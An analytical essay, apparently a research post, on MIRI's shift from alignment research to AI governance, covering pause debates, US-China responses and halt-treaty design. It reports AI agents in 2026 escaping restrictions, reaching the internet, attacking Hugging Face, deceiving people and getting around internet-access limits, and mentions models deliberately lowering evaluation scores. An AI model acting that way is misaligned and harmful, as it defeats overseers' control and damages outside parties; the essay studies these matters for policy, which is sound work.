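Jeremie and Edouard Harris are more worried about MIRI's tone. They founded Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024, and they take the danger very seriously. In an interview published as *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Liron Shapira asked whether governments should get bombs ready in case a data centre went rogue. Jeremie Harris said he disagreed with Yudkowsky on this point, because "certain things don't have to be said".

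*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reproduces former officials' praise for the book. Fiona Hill, a former senior director at the National Security Council, called it "a serious book in every respect". This shows that at least some people with her background will listen to a blunt case. But publishers print only favourable opinions, so the page can't show how many officials the book's title put off. Former officials can also speak more freely than serving ones, who may have to defend the policy to a president.

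An open letter from AI company employees in July 2026 was a better test of the milder approach. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 names on the day it appeared, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day. The signatories included Dario Amodei, several other founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

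The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the letter's wording allowed people who were unsure about extinction to sign it. Its drafters asked for preparations for a slowdown, not for the slowdown to begin. They wrote "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "shutdown", and they did not spell out the full threat. According to The AI Daily Brief, Soares called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but far from real candour.

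The signatories requested something close to the off switch that MIRI has wanted since 2024, though it is hard to imagine Amodei signing a demand for a worldwide halt. MIRI had argued that extreme proposals help by making others easier to discuss. If that is right, the blunt and mild campaigns support each other. The letter can't settle the question, because the signatories work in AI laboratories, had seen the technology for themselves, and might have signed the same letter even if MIRI had never spoken publicly.

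### Whether calls to stop weaken the fallback

Commenters on MIRI's 2024 update worried that its pessimism would drive people away from alignment research. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander made a related objection to everyone who tells AI companies to stop and their employees to quit. He called their position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz summarised Alexander's argument before attacking it. Alexander supports a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Under Plan C, the companies that care most about alignment would stay ahead and try to make their systems safe before anyone else catches up. He argues that if those companies stop, or their alignment researchers resign, less careful companies will build the most powerful systems instead. Alexander thinks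 many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C, so a campaigner who wrecks it to improve the chances of Plan A may be making a bad trade.

MIRI's main demand is for the worldwide halt that Alexander also wants. But MIRI has also said since 2022 that companies should stop building toward AGI, so the objection applies to it too. Whether the trade is bad depends on how good Plan C is. Let s1 again be the chance of survival with a halt and s0 the chance without one. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a halt by one percentage point and s1 is 50%. If s0 is 1%, the campaign adds about 0.49 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, and it would still be worthwhile if it cut s0 to 0.6%. If s0 is 30%, the campaign adds only 0.2 points, and it does more harm than good if it lowers s0 even to 29.7%. Yudkowsky and Alexander could therefore agree about a campaign's effects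 but disagree about whether to run it, because they estimate s0 differently.

Mowshowitz answers mainly on moral grounds that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He also says that resigning from a major laboratory while raising the alarm obviously works. Newspapers around the world reported Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September, which is some evidence that such resignations get attention.

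Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed a middle course in which one company announces that it has stopped its frontier training and moves the staff to alignment and products, so nobody has to be fired. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. If the others don't follow, it starts training again. A company with a six-month lead that tried this for two months would still be about four months ahead. Irving admits that a conditional pause requires the company to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really stopped, and that companies don't usually act on such evidence.

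In late November, Vitalik Buterin (2026), one of MIRI's largest donors, joined the argument with *Contra Scott on SURA*, comparing Plan C with the views of Americans who openly want their country to dominate AI. He found Alexander's tone much wiser but thought the two plans were equivalent, since in both the good side races ahead because it trusts itself more than others. He had only medium confidence in this view. Alexander replied that his first choice was still a mutual pause "including governments" and his second was a pause among the most careful companies (quoted on 3 December in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). The disagreement is therefore mainly about what to do if governments refuse.

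### The incidents of 2026

In summer 2026, incidents involving AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) gave governments a reason to reconsider. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien say the incidents began in May, when agents broke out of their restrictions inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested on their hacking ability. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had taken part. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents deceived people to get what they needed.

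No deaths have been reported, but this was much closer than COVID to the warning shot people had been arguing about in 2022. AI systems had done real damage outside the laboratory, against their developer's wishes, and the public soon knew about it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly posted in September, lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI wrote that the agents' behaviour "should serve as a warning shot to us all".

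The companies responded first. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. This roughly fits what Hubinger hoped for in 2022, when he expected warning shots mainly to change how laboratories behaved if they already took the risk seriously.

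In September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry and governments to slow the pace of frontier development. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) describes it as a proposal for outside evaluators working inside the companies, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a path to shared standards. It calls the proposal a strong start but says that a single company could not carry it out.

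The attack can't explain all of this, because Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), the company thought that stopping alone would be easier but would mostly hand the lead to someone else. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole industry. Each company would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced, but it seems better off racing whatever the others do. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the letter, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Companies in this position need somebody who can make the others stop too, which is why they asked the government for help.

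### How Washington and Beijing responded

President Trump declined to provide that kind of help. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, as CBS News and the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, cannot be enforced in court, and does not limit how powerful a system a company may train.

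American diplomacy went slightly better. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue about superintelligence. China confirmed the dialogue but said only that it was about AI. The announcement came about ten weeks after the attack, which is fast for two rivals. They had some practice, since they had agreed in November 2024 that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, and their economic officials were already discussing financial stability and misuse. In October, MIRI updated a memo that collects Chinese statements on AI governance, and argued from them that China had been willing to discuss the subject since at least 2017.

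Other groups were also asking governments for much more. The Future of Life Institute had published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Miotti, who runs a separate campaign called ControlAI, wrote in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Soares also argued for immediate action in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, in September 2026. He was still calling for governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems in October, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*.

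None of this shows that MIRI caused any of the official responses. Trump and Xi had plenty of reasons to discuss AI in September, with the attack, the letter and Amodei's essay all in the news, and several organisations were lobbying them. MIRI can fairly claim credit for the book, its own meetings with officials and Sherman showing the book to Congress. Its influence on anything larger would be very hard to separate from that of the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI or the incidents themselves.

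### Whether the response bears out Soares's claim

In 2022 Soares had argued that a warning shot probably wouldn't change much. Trump's refusal to slow AI down and the weakness of the accord both support Soares's view. So does Trump's rejection of the strongest proposals, which came from people inside the companies. Alex Zhao, another signatory from OpenAI, had warned that the fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, a worry Yudkowsky also had in 2021.

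The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic count against the claim if it is read broadly, to mean that warning shots change nothing. So does the new channel between the United States and China, because Soares had seen no comparable step on dangerous virus research after COVID. But neither the pauses nor the channel brought a halt much closer, since the companies can resume whenever they choose and the two governments can keep building superintelligence while they discuss it.

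The lack of a treaty by October is only weak evidence for Soares's claim, because even governments that were going to act would usually need more than three months to negotiate. Suppose someone was 70% confident in the claim before the attack. The chance of seeing no binding limit on training within three months might be 99% if Soares was right and 90% if he was wrong, so that person's confidence should rise only to about 72%. The president's refusal is stronger evidence. If a refusal were twice as likely when Soares was right as when he was wrong, confidence would rise from 70% to about 82%. These numbers are illustrative, and the president could change his mind.

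Soares now puts more weight on crises. In an interview for Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), he said that there were not decades left to negotiate, but that international agreements tend to come quickly in a crisis. He thought a deal between the United States and China alone would be enough to stop any company or other country from reaching superintelligence. He mentioned American export controls on some of Anthropic's models, Xi's remarks about not losing control of the technology, and Sanders's call for a pause as encouraging signs. This is more hopeful than his 2022 post, though the two are compatible if he thinks a crisis will probably fail to produce an agreement but is still the best chance of one. The export controls are legally binding, but they only govern who may get a model and don't prevent a company from training a stronger one.

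After interviewing arms control negotiators, the Harrises concluded that a formal treaty is not feasible, partly because the Senate would have to ratify it. But they expect an AI incident that kills people, such as a month-long power cut that leaves two million dead. They think Trump would then deal with Xi directly and insist that China stop. If they are right, Soares was correct about incidents like those of 2026 but may be wrong about worse ones.

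Their scenario also has a verification problem. Jeremie Harris said that nobody yet has the technology to check with confidence that China has stopped, which agrees with what Scher and colleagues wrote about remote monitoring in 2025. Two frightened presidents could agree to a halt within a week and then find that neither could verify the other's compliance. Inspectors living at the data centres could do some of the checking in the meantime, if each country let the other's inspectors in. The Technical Governance Team's research on inspections could therefore be useful in such a crisis even if MIRI's public campaign had persuaded neither president.

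## Which objections to governance MIRI dropped and which it kept

MIRI has kept some of its old distrust of governments. It expects some of them to cheat, so its draft treaty provides for inspectors, informers and air strikes.

Yudkowsky and Soares published some of the objections below. Others come from critics, or appeared in MIRI's writing only after it had turned to policy, so they can't explain why it stayed away earlier. Two later texts best show what became of the objections. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Soares reviewed the safety policies of the leading AI companies. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), Barnett and Scher compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They wrote it for the Technical Governance Team and say it does not represent the views of MIRI as a whole.

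| Objection | Who at MIRI published it | Position since 2023 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| States will not coordinate | Yudkowsky between 2008 and 2022, Soares in 2022 | The political will is missing, but people might create it | Weakened, and partly answered by the treaty's design |
| Officials have no safety standard to enforce | Soares in 2023, Bourgon in 2024 | Nobody can reliably tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one | Kept; the halt avoids the problem at the start |
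| Early rules fix bad ideas in place | Barnett and Scher in 2025; not known as an early MIRI argument | Bad policies could block a long halt | Taken up after the change |
| Public fear backfires | Yudkowsky in 2021 | The public should hear the whole argument | Dropped |
| Governments would build AGI themselves | Yudkowsky in 2021 | A national project would be extremely dangerous | Kept, and answered by binding governments too |
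| Policy work takes people from alignment research | Critics of the 2024 update, not MIRI's leaders | Soares would move effort away from alignment | Rejected |

### Whether states will coordinate

Yudkowsky did not expect enough states to agree to stop, and he thought a single defector could ruin any agreement they did reach.

Barnett and Scher still accept much of this. They write that winning over the people in charge is "the most difficult hurdle" even to building an off switch. In an appendix on points of disagreement, they list the political feasibility of a long halt as an assumption, without estimating how likely it is. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky's 2021 views on governments would find little there to change their mind. MIRI changed its forecast for the reasons Bourgon gave in 2024, but the evidence for the new forecast is still thin.

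The treaty's design better answers the worry about defectors, because a coalition that can stop them doesn't need everyone's consent. Yudkowsky's 2021 claim allowed for this, since it covered only governments unwilling to start nuclear wars over AI. The treaty would let its members bomb a data centre, possibly one belonging to a nuclear power. He could therefore support the treaty without retracting that claim, though he would have to be less certain about what Earth was "never going to" do.

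### Why a ban needs no test of safety

Many laws on dangerous products depend on a test. A regulator approves a drug, for example, after trials show that it works and does not harm too many people. To license superintelligence in the same way, a regulator would need a test that can tell a system that will do what people want from one that will kill them, and nobody has one.

Yudkowsky had made a related point about companies in 2017, writing that leaders without an alignment mindset can't easily tell who has it. Soares applied the idea to governments in an October 2023 MIRI post. He left alignment research off his list of priorities for them because he doubted that officials could judge progress in it, a problem he called "a major roadblock both for companies and for regulators". Barnett and Scher went further, concluding that an agreement to forbid misaligned AI while letting AI progress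 broadly continue was "currently impossible" because present methods can't be used to reliably distinguish misaligned AI from aligned AI.

This is a strong argument against licensing, but a halt does not require officials to sort safe systems from dangerous ones. It sets a limit on computation and forbids everything above it. Scher and colleagues state their limit in FLOP and propose to enforce it by tracking chips and checking how people use them. An inspector can check compliance from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run, without assessing the model's goals.

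An American and a Chinese inspector who disagree about alignment can still agree on a number of chips. They can also calculate how much computation a training run will use before it ends, so nobody has to switch on a possibly lethal system to test it. Governments can also set the limit low enough to leave a margin for error, which nobody knows how to do with a test of an AI's goals. The largest known run used about 500 times as much computation as the treaty would allow for a new model. If inspectors undercounted by a factor of ten, a run that appeared to meet the limit would still be at most a fiftieth of that size.

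Let m be the chance that a test wrongly passes a lethal system. If developers submit n lethal systems and the errors are independent, the chance that the regulator stops all of them is

(1 − m)^n.

If the test misses one lethal system in ten and developers submit ten such systems, the regulator stops them all only 35% of the time. If it misses one in a hundred, that rises to 90%. These numbers are illustrative, and a real regulator could not find out the test's miss rate in advance, because nobody has a superintelligence to try the test on.

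Companies run evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. Barnett and Scher warn that a developer, or the model itself, might deliberately lower the model's score, and that researchers don't know how to establish an upper limit on what a model can do. So an evaluation can give officials a reason to stop a project, but it can't show that the project is safe.

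A halt still requires some judgement, because somebody has to set the limit by guessing how much computation is dangerous. Barnett and Scher leave open whether the rules should cover only training or also the use of finished models, and whether they should aim to prevent only extinction or also disasters that would kill millions. Better algorithms would make any limit out of date, so Scher and colleagues also want to ban dangerous research. Enforcing that ban would take more judgement than counting chips, because officials would have to decide whether each proposal was likely to make general AI more capable, and they would sometimes be wrong.

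The off switch requires even more judgement, because governments that build one and wait must decide when to use it. Barnett and Scher write that false alarms could be costly, and that if officials press the switch too late, "humanity loses". An immediate halt would spare governments that decision.

The lack of a standard would become a problem again when someone wanted to end the halt. Barnett and Scher write that the field lacks "even a theoretical roadmap" for solving the technical problems with confidence. They want the halt to last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries", and they list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. The authorities would face smaller versions of the problem sooner, whenever they had to decide whether an AI for medicine or another narrow use was safe enough to allow.

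A halt is still useful if researchers can improve the test in the meantime. If thirty years of work reduced m from one in ten to one in a hundred, the regulator's chance of stopping all ten lethal systems would rise from 35% to 90%. If m did not change, the halt would only delay the same risk, though the regulator would be under less pressure because no rival could legally build the system first. Officials who wrongly decide to wait can also change their minds the following year, whereas MIRI believes nobody would survive a wrong decision to proceed.

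### What Soares thought of company safety policies

In autumn 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit and asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Soares and Matthew Gray reviewed the policies of every company except Inflection, which was added to the list late. In a MIRI post, Soares wrote that none of the policies was "close to adequate" and that he would give every company an F, though some Fs were much higher than others.

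Soares ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI just behind it, followed by DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Gray thought Anthropic and OpenAI were about equal. He persuaded Soares to move DeepMind above Microsoft, partly because DeepMind had mentioned biological weapons and Microsoft had not mentioned catastrophes.

Soares objected most to responsible scaling, under which a company keeps building more capable systems until some agreed warning sign appears. He thought nobody could scale frontier AI responsibly at that time. He wanted companies to reverse the default by promising not to scale up unless they really needed to, and by saying in advance what would count as needing to. He still thought it was good that companies had begun to name conditions for pausing.

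He accepted most of what the government had asked for. He thought evaluations were at least harmless and might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary. Reporting and monitoring systems could help governments learn who was building AI. He seems to have judged these measures largely by whether they would help bring about a halt or make one easier to enforce.

This is clearest in Soares's attitude to a rule requiring companies to show they understand how a model works before they build a larger one. Such a rule would come closer to a real safety standard than anything the companies had offered. Soares said he might recommend it, but he thought that regulators would find it very hard to apply and that it probably wouldn't be worth having if it "interferes at all" with a full and lasting halt.

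Soares wanted governments to limit the computation and capabilities of AI systems, centralise and monitor chips, stop the development of better chips indefinitely, and commission independent assessments of risk. He also wanted them to plan for when the leading companies say they can't proceed safely and small research groups are not far behind. Yudkowsky had described that situation in 2021, and Soares was now asking officials to prepare for it.

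He proposed that a panel of independent actuaries do the risk assessments. In theory, he wrote, each company would then pay a premium to everyone it put at risk. If the actuaries decided that a company had a 1% chance of killing eight billion people, and valued each life at $10 million, the premium would be $800 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output. To reduce it to $8 billion, the company would have to convince them that the risk was one in ten million.

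A premium on that scale would amount to a ban. The risk estimate would not need to be precise, because no company could pay at any figure between 1% and 90%. But the actuaries would have to take extinction seriously, because a panel that put the risk at one in a billion would let the company continue for $80 million. If officials can't judge alignment research, it is unclear how they would choose the right panel.

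### Four ways governments might respond

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher rated each of their four scenarios on four dangers. One is loss of control, in which AI disempowers humanity, which they think would probably lead to extinction. Another is lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a permanent global dictatorship. They based the ratings on general descriptions of the scenarios rather than on data.

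| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher imagine a halt in up to three stages. Governments first deal with any emergency, such as an AI that has escaped from its developer. They then impose a pause of months or years, and use that time to set up a moratorium that can last much longer. If the United States had a large enough lead, it could pause alone at first and use the time to negotiate. Barnett and Scher mention the ban on biological weapons and the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer as partial precedents. They admit that technologies restricted in this way often had only modest short-term benefits, while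 AI will be extremely useful before progress has to stop.

The halt does well in the table partly because the ratings assume that governments achieve it, but an attempt could fail. Suppose an attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the risk of extinction is 10% with a halt and 80% if the attempt fails and light regulation continues. The overall risk is then 76.5%. Someone who thought a national project would reduce the risk to 70% could reasonably prefer that project. To reject that conclusion, MIRI has to argue either that a halt is more likely to succeed or that a national project would reduce the risk by less. Barnett and Scher make the second argument.

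In the **national project** scenario, the American government takes control of AI development at home, works to keep other countries behind, and races to build superintelligence. It then uses its advantage to control AI everywhere. Barnett and Scher based the scenario on the writings of Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

They list seven ways the project could fail. The United States might not have a large enough lead, or dangerous abilities might spread to terrorists. Rivals might start a war. Progress might run into technical limits. The AI might be misaligned, it might not give its owner a decisive advantage, or someone in the government might use it to seize power. Any one of these would prevent the project from reaching its goal. If the chances were independent, a 90% chance of avoiding each failure would give the project about a 48% chance of avoiding all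 seven, and an 80% chance of avoiding each would give it about 21%.

The scenario closely resembles MIRI's old plan, in which one team with a long lead would use AGI to stop everyone else. Barnett and Scher suggest that if a national project goes ahead, it might be safer to aim for one specific strategic capability than for superintelligence, much as MIRI once wanted a minimal aligned AGI to do a few tasks. But they offer this as a way to make a very unsafe project slightly safer, and would much prefer that the project switch to enforcing a halt.

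MIRI has kept Yudkowsky's objection to government AGI. Barnett and Scher think China winning a race to superintelligence would be about as bad as America winning, because the system would probably be misaligned either way. The proposed treaty addresses this objection by covering states and their armed forces as well as companies.

Under light regulation, governments leave AI companies in charge, perhaps while helping them with security or limiting the race between them. This would alarm China less than a military project would. Some people hope it would also spread power more widely, though Barnett and Scher are unsure that it would. They don't expect the arrangement to last, since governments will want more control once AI affects national security. They also expect foreign states to steal the most capable models if security stays as it is.

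Barnett and Scher consider several ways it might end well. One company might gain a decisive advantage, but that would bring back most of the dangers of a national project. Defensive technology might improve enough to protect everyone, but they think some weapons, especially biological ones, are much easier to use than to stop, and threats of retaliation would not deter a terrorist who was willing to die. The United States and China might also agree to monitor each other while slowly building more capable systems. This could ease their fears of each other, but officials would still need to know which systems were aligned. Barnett and Scher treat the lack of a safety standard as a reason to prefer a halt rather than as an objection to governance in general.

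**Mutual sabotage.** Countries might also hold AI back by threatening to damage each other's projects, with cyberattacks at first and bombs if necessary. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues described a version of this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It requires much less trust than a treaty. But a country has to notice a dangerous project and disable it before the project succeeds, or

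time to detect + time to sabotage < time to finish.

If rival governments need two months to detect a project and one more to sabotage it, they can stop one that needs a year but not one that needs ten weeks. Barnett and Scher warn that AI able to do AI research could let a project finish very quickly, even with limited computing power. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for those governments to spy and interfere. Each successful attack might teach the victim how to prevent the next one.

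Governments could make this arrangement more stable by letting each other monitor their data centres or by dismantling some of their own. Barnett and Scher write that with enough such changes, the arrangement would start to look like an off switch. Even a stable version might not protect the world from misalignment, because two countries that no longer feared each other's weapons could still rush to build superintelligence for the money.

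Pessimism about coordination is a weaker reason to doubt that AI can be slowed than it seems, because states that will not cooperate might still sabotage each other's projects, for the same reasons that make them bad partners. MIRI's treaty uses some of this hostility by allowing members to attack a dangerous project, but it adds rules and inspectors so that fewer countries have to guess what the others are doing.

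### Public fear and lost researchers

One of Yudkowsky's reasons in 2021 for not wanting to frighten the public was that frightened people might prevent a careful project from using a breakthrough in alignment. This no longer matters much to Soares, who wants no AGI projects at all and so has little reason to protect a careful one. He wrote in the MIRI post that he wanted to redirect effort away from both AGI and alignment.

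Yudkowsky also feared that officials would use the public's alarm to argue for building AGI before rivals do. MIRI has not refuted this objection, but it now accepts the risk. It hopes that people who hear the whole argument will see that AGI would kill whoever built it first, along with everyone else.

The reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests that the old fear was reasonable. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to keep China out of AI governance. Both governments treated a warning about AI as a move in the race. But the warning came from the head of a leading American company, and his plan would have brought in China last. China might distrust a treaty less if it could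 veto decisions under it. MIRI has dropped this objection in practice, but the evidence on whether it should have is mixed.

Unlike Yudkowsky, who in 2021 feared that the public would be too frightened, Barnett and Scher also have to plan for a public that is not frightened enough. They ask what would happen if many people came to disapprove of a long moratorium, which could make it hard to maintain.

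The complaint that policy work takes people away from alignment comes mostly from critics of the 2024 update. Yudkowsky called research the main job in 2013, but he was setting priorities, not claiming that policy did harm. Thiergart's dissent was also about where MIRI could be most useful. The complaint matters little to Soares and Yudkowsky, who would leave alignment to enhanced people, but losing researchers to policy is a real drawback for anyone who thinks ordinary research has a fair chance of succeeding.

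### Early rules and the pacing proposals

People who oppose early regulation often argue that it will preserve mistaken ideas about a technology that is still changing. This does not seem to have been one of MIRI's reasons for avoiding policy before 2023. Barnett and Scher made a version of the argument in 2025, when they warned that "bad policies and norms" might prevent a moratorium. They also worried that too many chips and too much knowledge might spread before one began.

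In 2024, Bourgon had been more positive about early steps, because governments could build on them after a disaster. The two views are compatible, since some early measures help with a halt and others hinder it. A register of chips would be useful whatever governments decided later. A law that declared a model safe once it passed certain evaluations could give its developer a legal right to continue that officials might find hard to take away.

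Soares said the employees' letter of July 2026 was far from real candour, which is the closest MIRI has come to a verdict on pacing. His remark predates Amodei's essays, so it isn't a response to them, but MIRI's earlier arguments are relevant to what Amodei proposed.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. "Progress will still seem fast," he added. Alberto describes the plan's first step as putting independent evaluators inside AI companies.

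Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that "with the right choices" people can make the risks "very small", a view Mowshowitz calls the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". Amodei also named five elements that he thought any effective AI law should contain.

Evaluators working inside AI companies know how to check for carelessness, such as a skipped test or an unguarded system. But if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a company could follow every good practice and still build one that kills everyone, and the evaluators would have no standard by which to stop it. Soares's 2023 reasoning implies that they might still be useful, because they could make it obvious sooner that the company had to stop. But a slowdown during which progress still seems fast would not provide the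 decades that MIRI thinks alignment may need.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, made a similar criticism for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He quoted Amodei's view that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. He wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate, and he included Scher and colleagues' treaty among the deals they might seek.

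If this failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. MIRI's Barnett and Scher would see much less benefit in staying ahead, because they expect a misaligned superintelligence to cause extinction whoever builds it.

### Three explanations of the change

One explanation is that MIRI eventually conceded that the people who worked on governance had been right. MIRI admitted to misjudging the public, and Bourgon's case for policy was close to what Christiano had argued in 2022. MIRI also borrowed some of its methods from the governance field. For example, when Barnett and Scher explain why governments can control AI through chips, they cite a 2024 paper on the subject by Girish Sastry and colleagues.

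MIRI agrees with many governance researchers that governments should act, but it disagrees about how much action would be enough and does not support most of what they recommend. Soares gave every company's safety policy an F, and Barnett and Scher called light regulation "extremely unsafe". MIRI mostly values smaller measures as preparation for a halt.

The texts best support another explanation, that MIRI kept its premises and revised its estimates. In 2025, Barnett and Scher still believed that alignment might take decades, that rivals would catch up with anyone who stopped alone, and that no country could win a race to superintelligence. In October 2023, Soares hoped to buy time for human enhancement or "some other miracle", which was close to how Yudkowsky had spoken two years earlier. Both of Bourgon's reasons for the change were revised estimates, one about alignment research and one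 about the public.

This account is a little too simple, however. MIRI published no probabilities for either estimate before the change, so outsiders can't check how much the estimates changed. MIRI also changed its view of how a halt could work. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that stopping a technology usually required everyone's cooperation, but Scher and colleagues later designed a treaty that a powerful coalition could enforce on everyone else.

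A less flattering explanation is that MIRI turned to policy because its own plan had failed. This fits well with Bourgon's remark that every other plan looked even less likely to work.

The timing suggests this is not the full explanation. Barnett and Scher date the change to mid-2023, about two and a half years after Soares announced the failure but only a few months after Yudkowsky's Bankless interview and TIME article.

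After its alignment research failed, MIRI had no better option than governance, and the public's reaction gave it a reason to try. MIRI changed its position mostly because it revised its estimates of how likely each approach was to succeed. The governance researchers were right that people would listen, though MIRI still doubts that most of their proposals would work.

### Whether MIRI should have started in 2016

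If MIRI misjudged how people would react, it may have lost several years. Campaigners often allow six to ten years for a major reform, so a policy campaign begun in 2016, when the governance turn was getting under way, might have been ready for the interest that followed ChatGPT. It would have been running for ten years when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Governments could also have started to register AI chips while there were far fewer of them.

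The usual reply is that officials weren't listening. MIRI had no chatbot to show them in 2016, and people in the technology industry mostly dismissed the arguments, though they should have found them easiest to follow. A campaign then might have achieved nothing, or it might have persuaded a few officials that AGI was powerful and that their country should build it first.

The proposed halt would also have been harder to justify on technical grounds in 2016. It relies on a limit on computation, which makes sense only if larger training runs reliably produce more capable systems. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known evidence for this in language models in 2020. A campaigner asking for a limit in FLOP in 2016 would have struggled to explain why that was the right thing to count, and a reasonable official might have suspected that the next breakthrough would come from a clever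 idea and an ordinary computer.

These replies work better against a public campaign than against quiet preparation. Researchers can study how inspectors could tell what a chip is doing before any politician is worried about AI. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought secure remote monitoring might still need two to five years of work. If researchers had begun that work in 2016, some of it would be out of date by now because chips have changed, but governments might have had a usable system when they first became interested.

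Preparing earlier need not have cost much either. MIRI's governance team had four researchers in spring 2026, while MIRI spent more than $7 million in 2020 on a programme whose main research push largely failed. Its leaders could not have known the research would fail, and they had good reasons to think mathematicians should do mathematics. But they already expected alignment to be extremely hard, so they had some reason to pay a few people to prepare in case it took too long.
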